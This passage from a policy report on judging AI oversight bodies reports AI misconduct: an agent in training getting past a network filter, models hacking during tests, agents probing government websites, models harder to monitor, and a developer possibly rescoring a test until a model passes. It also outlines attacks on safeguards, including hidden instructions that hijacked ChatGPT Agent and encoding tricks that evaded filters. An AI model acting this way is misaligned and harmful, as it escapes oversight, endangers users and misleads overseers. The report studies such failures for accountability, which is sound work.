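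Burns and Fall directed the centre for an average of about seven weeks each, which gives a turnover of more than 7. The highest figure among Hanretty and Koop's 87 agencies was 0.73. The comparison is unfair because their figures cover many years, and the centre's would fall if the assessor included earlier directors. Hanretty and Koop's vulnerability measure would not count either departure, because neither followed a change of government.

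The reasons for the departures matter more than the rate. A rule against hiring anyone from a developer could protect the centre from industry. But if the Washington Post's account is right, Burns's removal looks more like political interference than such a safeguard. CNews' *Директор по ИИ в администрации Трампа подал в отставку, проработав три месяца* (2026) reports that the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Fall's departure after three months is weaker evidence because his post may have been temporary, so the assessor should ask what term he was offered.

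Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre while keeping his main job, and he still held both posts in November. An acting head with another job has less time for the centre and may find it harder to defend an unpopular finding.

The end of public reports affects the centre's reach most directly. The centre may still be testing models and sharing results within government, but customers, journalists and Congress cannot use unpublished reports to put pressure on a developer, and outsiders cannot check whether officials softened a finding. The assessor should ask how many reports the centre has finished since the halt, who decided not to publish them, and whether that person gave a reason.

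The centre's regular budget was $10 million a year in both July and November, so an assessor who compared only those figures would conclude that nothing had changed.

### The case for working closely with the White House

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where AI decisions are made. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, because a finding sent straight to the president's advisers might delay a dangerous release, while the same finding in a NIST report might get no response.

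The centre may already have been losing influence in its old position. CNews, citing CNBC, reported that in July the White House created an AI safety programme called Gold Eagle, which included the Commerce Department but not the centre.

Influence that depends on a few officials can disappear when they leave. The two White House officials who were to oversee the centre's staff were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported in November that Cairncross was leaving, about five weeks after the planned move became public. Cairncross had carried out an order meant to give the government more information about models before their release, and had clashed with colleagues and companies over oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *White House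 Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The centre has no say in whether his successor takes the same interest in its work.

AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* describes a similar trade-off for American regulators in general. Coordination with the White House can make policy more consistent across government, but it ties decisions to political priorities that may change.

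The assessor can test both views by recording influence and independence separately. If the centre's budget rises, or companies give it earlier access after the White House intervenes, closeness to government has increased its influence. If officials delay or rewrite its findings, the centre has lost some independence, which could happen even as its influence grows. By November the move had brought neither a larger regular budget nor a permanent director, though it was too early to expect much.

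Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by law. The research on regulators suggests that this would help somewhat. But it would not protect the director or guarantee publication unless the law also covered those points.

### What developers control

A developer can have power over a body it neither funds nor manages, as Anthropic showed by withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. A tester who expects to need a company's help again has a reason to be careful about what to publish, even if nobody makes a threat.

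Developers are also the main employers of people who know how to build frontier models, so a public body that wants those skills will often hire from developers. Burns at the American centre and Wout Schellaert at the European Commission had both worked for developers, but this is not evidence that either favoured a former employer.

Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* used the previous and later jobs of senior staff to judge how close European regulators were to business, and found that regulators and business were relatively separate. An AI oversight body would probably look closer to developers, because people can learn the work in fewer places. Suppose it has 40 technical staff and 8 leave over two years, 5 of them for developers. Those five are 63 per cent of the leavers but only about 13 per cent of the team. The assessor should give both figures and check whether any of the five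 had recently tested their new employer's models. Moves to developers deserve more attention than moves from them, because the hope of a future job can influence testers' decisions while they are still in post.

Developers can also influence the rules. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and consulted developers, among others. Developers' advice can improve a rule, because they know which tests are practical, but it can also weaken it. The assessor can compare successive drafts, list the commitments that were weakened after developers objected, and check whether the drafters gave a convincing technical reason for each change.

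A developer's support for an oversight body is also hard to interpret. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and backing. OpenAI may want better tests, or it may prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator that could fine it.

Gilardi and Maggetti suggested that an agency with little independence from politicians should have a lot from companies, since it cannot answer to both. That may not hold if politicians and companies want the same thing. Critics of the American centre's new reporting line worry that officials will mute its findings to please the technology industry. But the same administration ordered Anthropic in June to block foreign customers from its models, and lifted the ban by the end of the month. Political control could therefore make oversight harsher or more lenient at different times.

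### Who can dismiss the supervisor?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators do not control a developer unless someone independent can stop it. They propose supervisors inside each company, with their own funding and the authority to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also treat a power to stop a company as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

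In addition to these two questions, an assessor should ask who can cut off the oversight body's access. No developer pays the UK institute's staff or can dismiss its head, so the institute passes the test for independence from industry, but Anthropic could still withhold a model from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise elsewhere that supervisors may depend on companies for information, access and expertise. An assessor learns more from the questions about pay and dismissal when asking them about government, as the departures at the American centre show.

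The paper offers limited evidence. It examines fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. It does not compare mechanisms that worked with similar ones that failed, and it acknowledges that the theories it draws on don't prove that its proposals would work. One of its examples shows that strong powers are not enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

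Industry fees can make an agency more independent of government but less independent of developers. Gilardi's index gives full marks for funding to an agency financed by such fees, because politicians cannot easily cut them. In AI, a few companies would pay most of the fees. If four developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund, one could remove a quarter of the budget by leaving. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a pooled fund under an independent body, which would prevent a company from paying its own supervisors directly. Contributions would also have to be compulsory to prevent companies from withdrawing.

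### Pressure on the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has better legal protection from national governments than from the rest of the European Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government. But the Commission holds the power to fine, so commissioners concerned about trade or industry can try to influence a case. Some of the office's units also promote European AI while others enforce the rules, and these two jobs may conflict.

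The US government has objected strongly to European penalties on American technology companies. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Press reports said the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the decision for several days. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

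Neither fine was imposed under the AI Act, and other teams prepared them. The fines show that the Commission can penalise American companies despite threats, and that trade concerns can affect at least the timing of a penalty. They don't show how large the fines would have been without the pressure, or which cases officials never opened.

The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are only a modest sign of independence, because asking questions carries much less political risk than imposing a fine. The office's powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it would be too early then to conclude much from a lack of fines. Over time, the assessor can compare how long the Commission takes to decide after officials recommend action, and check whether it treats American, European and Chinese developers alike when the evidence is similar. If the recommendations stay confidential,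 parliamentary questions, court cases and former officials may be the only sources.

### Look for decisions that cost something

Independence is easiest to see when a body does something a powerful organisation didn't want. An assessor can look for three kinds of decision and ask for documents about each.

- The body published a finding that a developer disputed. The assessor should compare the draft with the published version, since a developer may have removed the most damaging part before disputing the rest.
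- The body refused a developer's terms, for example by turning down a test because the company wanted a veto over publication. Such refusals are rarely public, so the assessor may have to ask both sides.
- The body acted at political cost, for example by criticising a company that its own government was supporting. The assessor should record what officials risked at the time, because a decision can look safe afterwards.

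The UK institute partly meets the first test. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about why newer models behaved better in tests, but this was a scientific dispute, which is weaker evidence than publishing a finding that the company wanted to suppress.

A body with no such decisions may be captured, but companies may also obey it so readily that no dispute becomes public. Suppose a captured body has a 5 per cent chance of a public clash in any year, an independent one has a 30 per cent chance, and the assessor at first thinks both equally likely. After three years without a clash, the probability that the body is captured rises from 50 to 71 per cent:

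0.95³ ÷ (0.95³ + 0.70³) = 71 per cent

If companies usually obey the independent body, it might have only a 10 per cent chance of a clash each year. The same three quiet years would then raise the probability of capture to just 54 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate that an absence of clashes is good evidence of capture only where an independent body would often have clashed.

Private records can help show whether testers' public silence means that companies listened or that the testers were captured. If testers raised 30 objections over three years and developers changed their plans after 24 of them, the companies probably listened. Capture is more likely if testers raised only two objections while other evaluators found serious faults in the same models, though the testers may also have lacked the skill or access to find those faults.

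## Follow findings through to changes in developers' conduct

Federal Reserve supervisors had the legal right to inspect Silicon Valley Bank, and by 2022 they knew it was badly managed. The bank still collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had not made them fix the problems quickly enough.

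### Two years of warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Federal Reserve OIG (2023), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, says that in February 2021 examiners issued three urgent findings about the bank's technology and told its managers to expect an enforcement action. After talks with officials in Washington and California, the examiners dropped the plan and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead. According to the Federal Reserve's review, staff thought policymakers would not pursue the action.

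In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Supervisors discussed lowering the bank's ratings that autumn but waited until August 2022 because they wanted more evidence. Meanwhile they had begun drafting a memorandum of understanding, an agreement committing the bank to specific repairs. More than seven months later it was still a draft, and the bank failed before receiving it, 25 months after examiners first planned to act.

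Adding staff did not prevent the delay. The Federal Reserve decided in 2021 to expand the bank's supervisory team from about 8 people to 20, though key members were still joining in August 2022. The new team found serious faults, but it needed time to learn about the bank and hesitated to lower ratings that another team had recently confirmed.

The bank also responded to at least one problem by changing how it measured its risk without reducing it. It had repeatedly exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk since 2017, and in April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing their model's assumptions about deposits. An AI developer could similarly change how it scores a dangerous-capability test until the model passes.

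This is one failure, and its causes are easier to see in hindsight. The Federal Reserve itself warned that a single event makes it hard to divide the blame among managers, supervisors and weaker rules.

### Measure the repair as well as the finding

An assessor can use four measures of follow-through.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share remedied | Findings repaired ÷ all findings from the same period | Counting a promise as a repair |
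| Time to remedy | Median time from finding to repair, including faults still open | Averaging only the repaired faults |
| Share rechecked | Repairs the body tested itself ÷ all repairs reported | Relying on the developer's word |
| Response to refusal | What the body did after a refusal or missed deadline, and how soon | Recording only the cases that ended well |

Open faults make a large difference to the second measure. If a developer repairs six faults after 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 6 months and four others are still open after a year, the average for the repaired faults is 3 months, but the median for all ten is 6 months. An assessor who used the average would reward the developer for giving up on difficult repairs.

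Banking provides a rough standard for how long fixes take. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined all 6,775 concerns that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, issued between January 2018 and May 2023. About 72 per cent closed within two years, and 12 per cent stayed open for more than four. Problems with technology or a bank's whole organisation often took longest. A developer can sometimes repair a software flaw in a day but may need a year to reorganise how it approves releases, so the assessor should compare repair times for similar kinds of fault.

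The same regulator's examiners must check progress every quarter until they confirm that a repair will last. At another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, staff had to assemble data on some types of finding by hand from examiners' spreadsheets. An AI oversight body with no central list of its findings can't know how many of them developers have repaired, so asking for that list is a good first test.

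Escalation rules help with refusals. Since August 2023, the corporation's examiners have had to consider stronger action when a fault remains at the next examination, and to explain in writing if they decide against it. The GAO also wants Congress to consider triggers that would force regulators to act early on signs such as poor management. It cited the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Automatic triggers reduce delay, but they can force a regulator to act on a misleading number. That risk is bigger in AI, where the tests are less settled than a bank's accounts.

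### The EU AI Office's first four months

The EU AI Office began using its powers within weeks of getting them on 2 August 2026. Mondaq dates its first requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the office. A copy of one of the requests would show the correct date.

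Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Developers still had to answer if the requests concerned their general-purpose models, so an assessor should check the legal basis stated in the document.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 24 August | Requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release | Output |
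| About the same time | Requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data | Output |
| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Output |
| 24 November | Replies from both companies | Information received |
| Early December | Press report of planned formal proceedings | Unconfirmed plan |

Mondaq describes two sets of requests in August, one on safety and one on training data, but Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes a single round that went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's account may reconcile them, since he says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. These accounts do not show that the office questioned 30 companies about dangerous models.

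Sources also disagree on when the office sent the incident questions. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* both say October. But according to ECO, Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent them the previous Friday, 6 November. She is the better source, and the October reports may refer to the earlier requests. By her date, the office sent the questions 108 days after OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became public. The companies' replies arrived 18 days later, according to KultureGeek.

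In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An assessor in December 2026 should therefore record no formal proceedings or fines, and mention the reported plan in a note.

All three rounds of requests are outputs. The replies are more valuable because they may have given officials new information, but they don't show that a developer changed anything. The office's public record for its first four months therefore contains no outcomes. It is too early to call this a failure, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took more than four months to draft one agreement.

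The requests about training data could produce the first measurable outcome. Each of the 30 or more companies had failed to publish a summary of its training data, so anyone can check whether it has since posted one on its website. If 18 of 30 companies did so within six months, 60 per cent would have remedied the failure. The assessor would also need to read the summaries, because a company could publish one too vague to be useful.

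According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Their replies may list real improvements, which could be evidence of changed conduct. But the companies could have made all these improvements before the questions arrived, and the Commission would need to check that they work.

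In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, model withdrawals and fines where necessary.

Any stronger measure may face a legal challenge. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the AI Act's rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If a court rejects that interpretation, the incident cases could end without a remedy even if the facts are clear.

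### Faults that government testers found

Testing by the British and American bodies has led to more documented fixes, although neither body can order a company to make one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, gives a similar account.

| Testers | Fault | Developer's response | Who reports the response | Rechecked? |
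|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI | Not stated |
| UK institute, May–August 2025 | More than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse | Changes to the product, enforcement and filters for some of them | OpenAI | Repeated rounds, but no result for each fault |
| CAISI and UK institute, by September 2025 | A false claim of human review got past Anthropic's filter | Patched | Anthropic | Not stated |
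| CAISI and UK institute, by September 2025 | An encoding method that hid harmful conversations from the filter | Redesigned the safeguards | Anthropic | Not stated |
| UK institute, August 2026 | Models hacked during tests | A developer promised to investigate | Axios | No repair reported yet |

The most detailed case is ChatGPT Agent, an AI agent that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's testers found two software flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers had studied the product before its release but attacked the released version, so the repair protected people who were already using it.

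The UK institute's work with OpenAI is the best evidence of rechecking. Its testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. By the end, developing an attack that worked across many harmful requests required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI reported that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before.

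Both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, and they chose which cases to publish. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the work and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. This modestly corroborates the posts, because the institute probably wouldn't have recommended accounts it thought were wrong. But nobody has published a full list of findings, including those the companies rejected or left unresolved, so the table can't show what share was fixed. OpenAI wrote only that "some" of the institute's reports led to each type of repair.

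Private evaluators have the same difficulty rechecking fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched the weaknesses they found in its monitoring of agents, but the two evaluators had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

A claimed repair can also be hard to reconcile with the known dates. Dan Lahav, head of the testing firm Irregular, blamed a configuration error for several of the 2026 hacks and said the firm had solved it on "the same day where everything happened", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. But the incidents in tests linked to the firm occurred over several months. Lahav may have meant the day the firm discovered the error, in which case the error had existed for much longer than a day.

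The August 2026 case shows why an assessor should note which organization changed its conduct. After the UK institute disclosed further hacking during its tests, one developer promised its own investigation. The institute was meanwhile building network controls and live monitoring for its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Those controls could prevent another accident, but they are changes at the institute and aren't evidence of its influence on the developer.

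A broader measure is the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for some types of harmful request. Measuring effort is closer to measuring an outcome than counting patches is, because it shows whether attacks have become harder. But weaknesses remained, and the institute's findings were only one possible reason for the improvement.

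### A model withdrawn by government order

The clearest case of an American authority changing a release involved an order rather than a request or a voluntary test. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both models. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

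The order immediately changed Anthropic's conduct, but it is less clear what the company repaired. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). His statement doesn't identify a fault, a repair or a retest. An assessor could record that the release changed, but would need more evidence to record that it became safer.

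The Commerce Department deserves the credit for the change because it used its power over exports. CAISI deserves a share only if there is evidence that its tests led to the order or helped end it.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both companies objected to such decisions. Anthropic wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, while OpenAI warned that restricted access kept useful tools from people defending computer systems, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Their objections are evidence that the government changed what they did, since neither would have chosen these restrictions. The companies also raise a fair question about whether the changes did more good than harm.

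### Would the developer have changed anyway?

When a developer fixes a problem after an oversight body's finding, the body may still have had little influence on the fix. Measuring that influence requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done if the body had not existed, called the counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

OpenAI, for example, might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent without CAISI, since its other testing included more than 5,000 hours on safeguards against biological misuse alone. If OpenAI's staff would have found the flaws three months later, CAISI gave users three extra months of protection, and its contribution was larger if an attacker would have found them first. No one can know what would have happened without CAISI, so the claim that "CAISI fixed two flaws" is too strong.

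The opposite error is to ignore deterrence, where a developer behaves better because it expects someone to check. For example, eight of twelve developers might skip an outside safety test if nobody were watching, but only two might skip it once a regulator can ask for the results. The regulator's records would contain two violations and perhaps two repairs. They would not list the six developers that ran the test because of the regulator, although those six account for most of its effect.

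A stronger deterrent can therefore leave fewer repairs to record. The count would be just as low if all but two of the developers had always intended to run the test, or if the regulator had missed several violations. Counting repairs can't distinguish these cases, so the assessor needs a comparison with developers, periods or decisions that the regulator did not affect.

### Random inspections in California

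Researchers have made such a comparison in workplace safety. California's regulator selected some workplaces for inspection at random, which created something close to a clinical trial. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

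Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury compensation costs than the others. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, though they could have missed small effects.

The result is convincing because visits were assigned at random rather than based on the regulator's suspicions, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

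The study measured only the effect of a visit. Firms in the comparison group also knew an inspector might come, and some may have improved safety for that reason. If so, the regulator's total effect was larger than 9 per cent. The result also depends on the setting, since extra random inspections achieved little in Gujarat.

The design works best with many similar sites. The same researchers later ran a large randomised study of federal inspections at some of America's most hazardous workplaces, according to the foundation Arnold Ventures. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, too few to detect an effect of this size.

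By a rough calculation, an inspection lottery among twelve developers would have to run for more than 15 years to reliably detect a 9 per cent reduction in incidents. If each developer has 20 incidents a year and the lottery assigns six developers to inspection, each group would have about 120 incidents a year. A 9 per cent reduction would leave about 109 in the inspected group, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 11. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction would require about 1,850 incidents in each group. Differences between the companies would make the reduction even harder to detect.

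Developers also react to each other. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed an attack, so an inspection at one company can change behaviour at another in the comparison group. Few governments would leave a potentially dangerous developer uninspected just because it was randomly assigned to that group.

An oversight body can still randomise smaller decisions. Suppose it has 60 minor findings and announces a retest date for 30 of them, chosen at random. If developers fix 24 of those but only 15 of the other 30, the announcement probably made a difference. This would show whether rechecking works, but not whether the body as a whole does.

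### Comparisons that work with few developers

The simplest alternative is to compare developers that a rule covers with developers it doesn't, before and after it begins. Suppose outside testing rises from 40 to 70 per cent of major releases at covered developers, and from 40 to 60 per cent at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

(70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10 percentage points

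This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. That is doubtful for AI, because the EU's rules cover nearly all the leading developers that sell there, and the developers they don't cover may be smaller or less advanced. A developer may also use the same safeguards worldwide, so that a European rule improves models in countries it doesn't cover and the comparison understates the rule's effect.

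Comparing models within one company avoids some of these problems. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line with the AI Act, while newer models must already comply. If a company publishes training summaries only for its newer models, the later deadline for older models is a plausible reason. But the company might also have kept poor records for the older models, so the assessor should ask about that.

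Another approach is to check whether developers change their conduct when an oversight body's new power takes effect. August 2026 is a poor date for studying safety practices this way, because OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack had become public twelve days before the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect. A developer that tightened its controls that month could have been reacting to either event. The change in enforcement was also gradual. The AI Office had already been discussing compliance with developers for a year, and the Commission said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

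Training summaries make a better test because they have little to do with hacking. An assessor could count how many of the 30 or so companies published one in each month before and after the August requests. If publications had been rare and then rose sharply before the reply deadline, the requests would be the most likely cause. A steady rise that began in spring would suggest another cause.

For a single decision, process tracing is usually the best method. The assessor lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it. Timing can eliminate an explanation, since a request can't cause a decision made before anyone expected the request. Documents can strongly support an explanation, for example if meeting minutes record that a release was delayed because of a regulator's question. The absence of such a document is weaker evidence against the explanation,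 because executives don't write down all their reasons.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to stop some work in 2026 are good cases for process tracing. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

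On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25 the company had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

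At least four explanations are possible for OpenAI's two pauses, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence it would leave | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The pause follows a technical failure and ends when safeguards improve | A good fit in September, when OpenAI made new safeguards a condition for resuming |
| Publicity | The pause follows damaging news, and the company announces it widely | Both pauses came after heavy coverage of incidents |
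| Liability | Lawyers influence the decision, or it follows a legal threat | US states were investigating by November, but no document links this to the pauses |
| Oversight | A regulator's request comes first, or internal documents cite one | The EU's first requests came after the August announcement, and its incident questions after both pauses |

The timing rules out the EU AI Office's formal requests as the cause of OpenAI's August pause, but it doesn't rule out deterrence. If the two-week pause had just ended on 18 August, it began around 4 August, two days after the Commission's powers took effect. However, OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack, which gave it an obvious reason to pause with or without a European regulator.

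Company policy best explains the September pause if the escape on 20 September caused it, because OpenAI responded within five days and limited the pause to models using tools. If the government websites were the main reason, publicity and liability become more plausible explanations. The two news reports disagree about the reason for the pause, and an assessor should settle this before giving anyone credit.

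American oversight could also have influenced OpenAI without a new order. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market in a day, and the government had asked OpenAI to restrict a release. OpenAI's managers may have paused training partly to avoid another intervention, but they would also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and lost customers.

Oversight can also shape a company's own policy. A developer may write a safety policy because a law requires one or because it expects such a law. If OpenAI paused because its policy required it to, the assessor still has to ask when OpenAI adopted the relevant rule and whether regulators influenced the wording.

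Dated internal messages from the days before each pause would be the best evidence, especially if they show what managers expected to happen if training continued. The Commission may already have some relevant evidence, since it asked both companies how their practices had changed after the incidents. Until such evidence appears, the EU AI Office's performance entry should not credit the office for the August pause and should list its influence on the September pause as possible but unproven.

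## Combine the results and report the uncertainty

Once an assessor has examined all five links, readers will usually want a single number. Which body ranks higher can depend on the formula used to calculate that number. In this example, body A is good at everything except getting developers to fix problems, while body B is mediocre on all five links.

| | Legal coverage | Access and ability | Detection | Independence | Follow-through | Average | Product | Weakest link |
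|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.051 | 0.1 |
| Body B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.065 | 0.5 |

A leads on the average. B leads if the assessor multiplies the scores or takes the lowest one.

### When each rule fits

Averaging the results makes sense only if strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. That can be true within a link, since prompt reports from companies partly make up for a poor whistleblower channel. It is rarely true between links, because a fault found through excellent access still goes unrepaired if the developer ignores it.

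Multiplying the scores is appropriate when each score is the probability that a step succeeds and the steps must succeed one after another. A's result would then mean that a dangerous practice has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all five steps and being repaired. But each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a body has powers over half of all developers and good access to half. If these are the same developers, it has both powers and good access at 50 per cent of developers, not the 25 per cent that multiplying the two shares gives.

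The product also shrinks whenever the assessor splits a link in two, even though the oversight body is no worse. Five scores of 0.6 multiply to 0.078, and six multiply to 0.047. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of a five-link product, corrects for this. It is 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, so B still scores slightly higher.

The weakest-link rule fits when one broken link blocks everything else, and it is the most useful rule for deciding what to improve first. But it gives a body with one poor link the same score as a body with five.

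### Scores that look more exact than they are

Scores such as 0.9 and 0.1 are judgements, although all three rules treat them as measurements. The scores are ordinal, so they rank bodies without showing how far apart the bodies are. A would overtake B on the product if its score for follow-through were 0.13 instead of 0.10, a difference too small for any assessor to detect.

Using words for grades doesn't solve the problem if someone later turns the words into numbers. Suppose body C is strong on access and weak on follow-through, while body D is partial on both. If weak, partial and strong count as 1, 2 and 3, both average 2. With the same evidence, C ranks higher, by 2.5 to 2, if strong counts as 4 instead, and D ranks higher, by 2 to 1.5, if weak counts as 0 instead.

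The weakest-link rule needs no such numbers, but it still assumes that "weak" is equally bad for every link.

Reporting each product as a range shows how uncertain it is. If every score in the first example could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, A's product lies between 0 and 0.16 and B's between 0.025 and 0.144. B's range falls entirely within A's, so the products give no good reason to prefer either body.

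A profile of five grades, each with its evidence, is therefore usually more useful than a total. A reader who cares mainly about incidents can look at the detection grade, and one who disagrees with a grade can check its source. If a ministry insists on one number, the assessor can publish the result under all three rules. If the rules produce different orders, the ministry should know that the order depends on the choice of rule.

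### Indices of national AI policy

Published schemes for combining scores can reward plans over working institutions. An appendix to the twenty-jurisdiction study by Schwab and colleagues gives a jurisdiction 10 points for a founding AI safety institute, 8 for an established regulatory body, 5 for an announced one and 2 for a proposed one. A similar scale for general AI laws gives 10 for full enforcement and 4 for a pending bill. On these two measures, a country with an announced body and a pending bill averages 4.5, while a country with a working body and no bill averages 4. The study averages these measures with up to five others, which reduces the effect.

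*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful method. It divides a country's AI policy into five equally weighted categories: risk and safety; effectiveness and feasibility; scope; users' rights; and economic and social effects. The categories contain 25 criteria in total, and evaluators score the parts of each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive).

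Oversight bodies are one of six criteria in the effectiveness category, so they make up 3.3 per cent of the total score. Economic growth, one of five criteria in its category, makes up 4 per cent. The criterion for oversight bodies has four parts: the body's mandate, its independence and authority, its resources and expertise, and its coordination with other agencies. If a country went from the lowest to the highest score on all four, its total would rise by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Enforceability is a separate criterion with the same weight.

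The scores also measure policy on paper. A country can get full marks for resources if its policy guarantees long-term funding, requires experts and includes plans to recruit and keep them, even if most of the posts are empty. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overrate a well-drafted law with weak enforcement and underrate an institution that works well without detailed published rules. They have not yet published full scores for any country, so nobody knows how often two evaluators would agree.

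An assessor of oversight bodies can still borrow several of the evaluators' rules. The evaluators fix the list of documents and the cut-off date before they start, cite a provision for every score, and score separately before discussing their differences. They give a provision a 1 if a proper search shows that it is absent, but mark it "not scorable" and leave it out of the average if they cannot judge it.

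Leaving items out can inflate a score. Suppose the four parts of a criterion would score 4, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.75. If the government keeps the evidence for the last part secret, the average of the other three rises to 3.33. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to report what share of the items they could score, and readers should look at that share before the total.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has wider coverage, with 135 countries and jurisdictions. It assesses government initiatives, the work of civil society groups and general conditions in each country as well as legal texts. It gives equal weight to five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. Researchers then deduct points for AI systems with unacceptable risks, so a country can't offset them simply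 by scoring well elsewhere.

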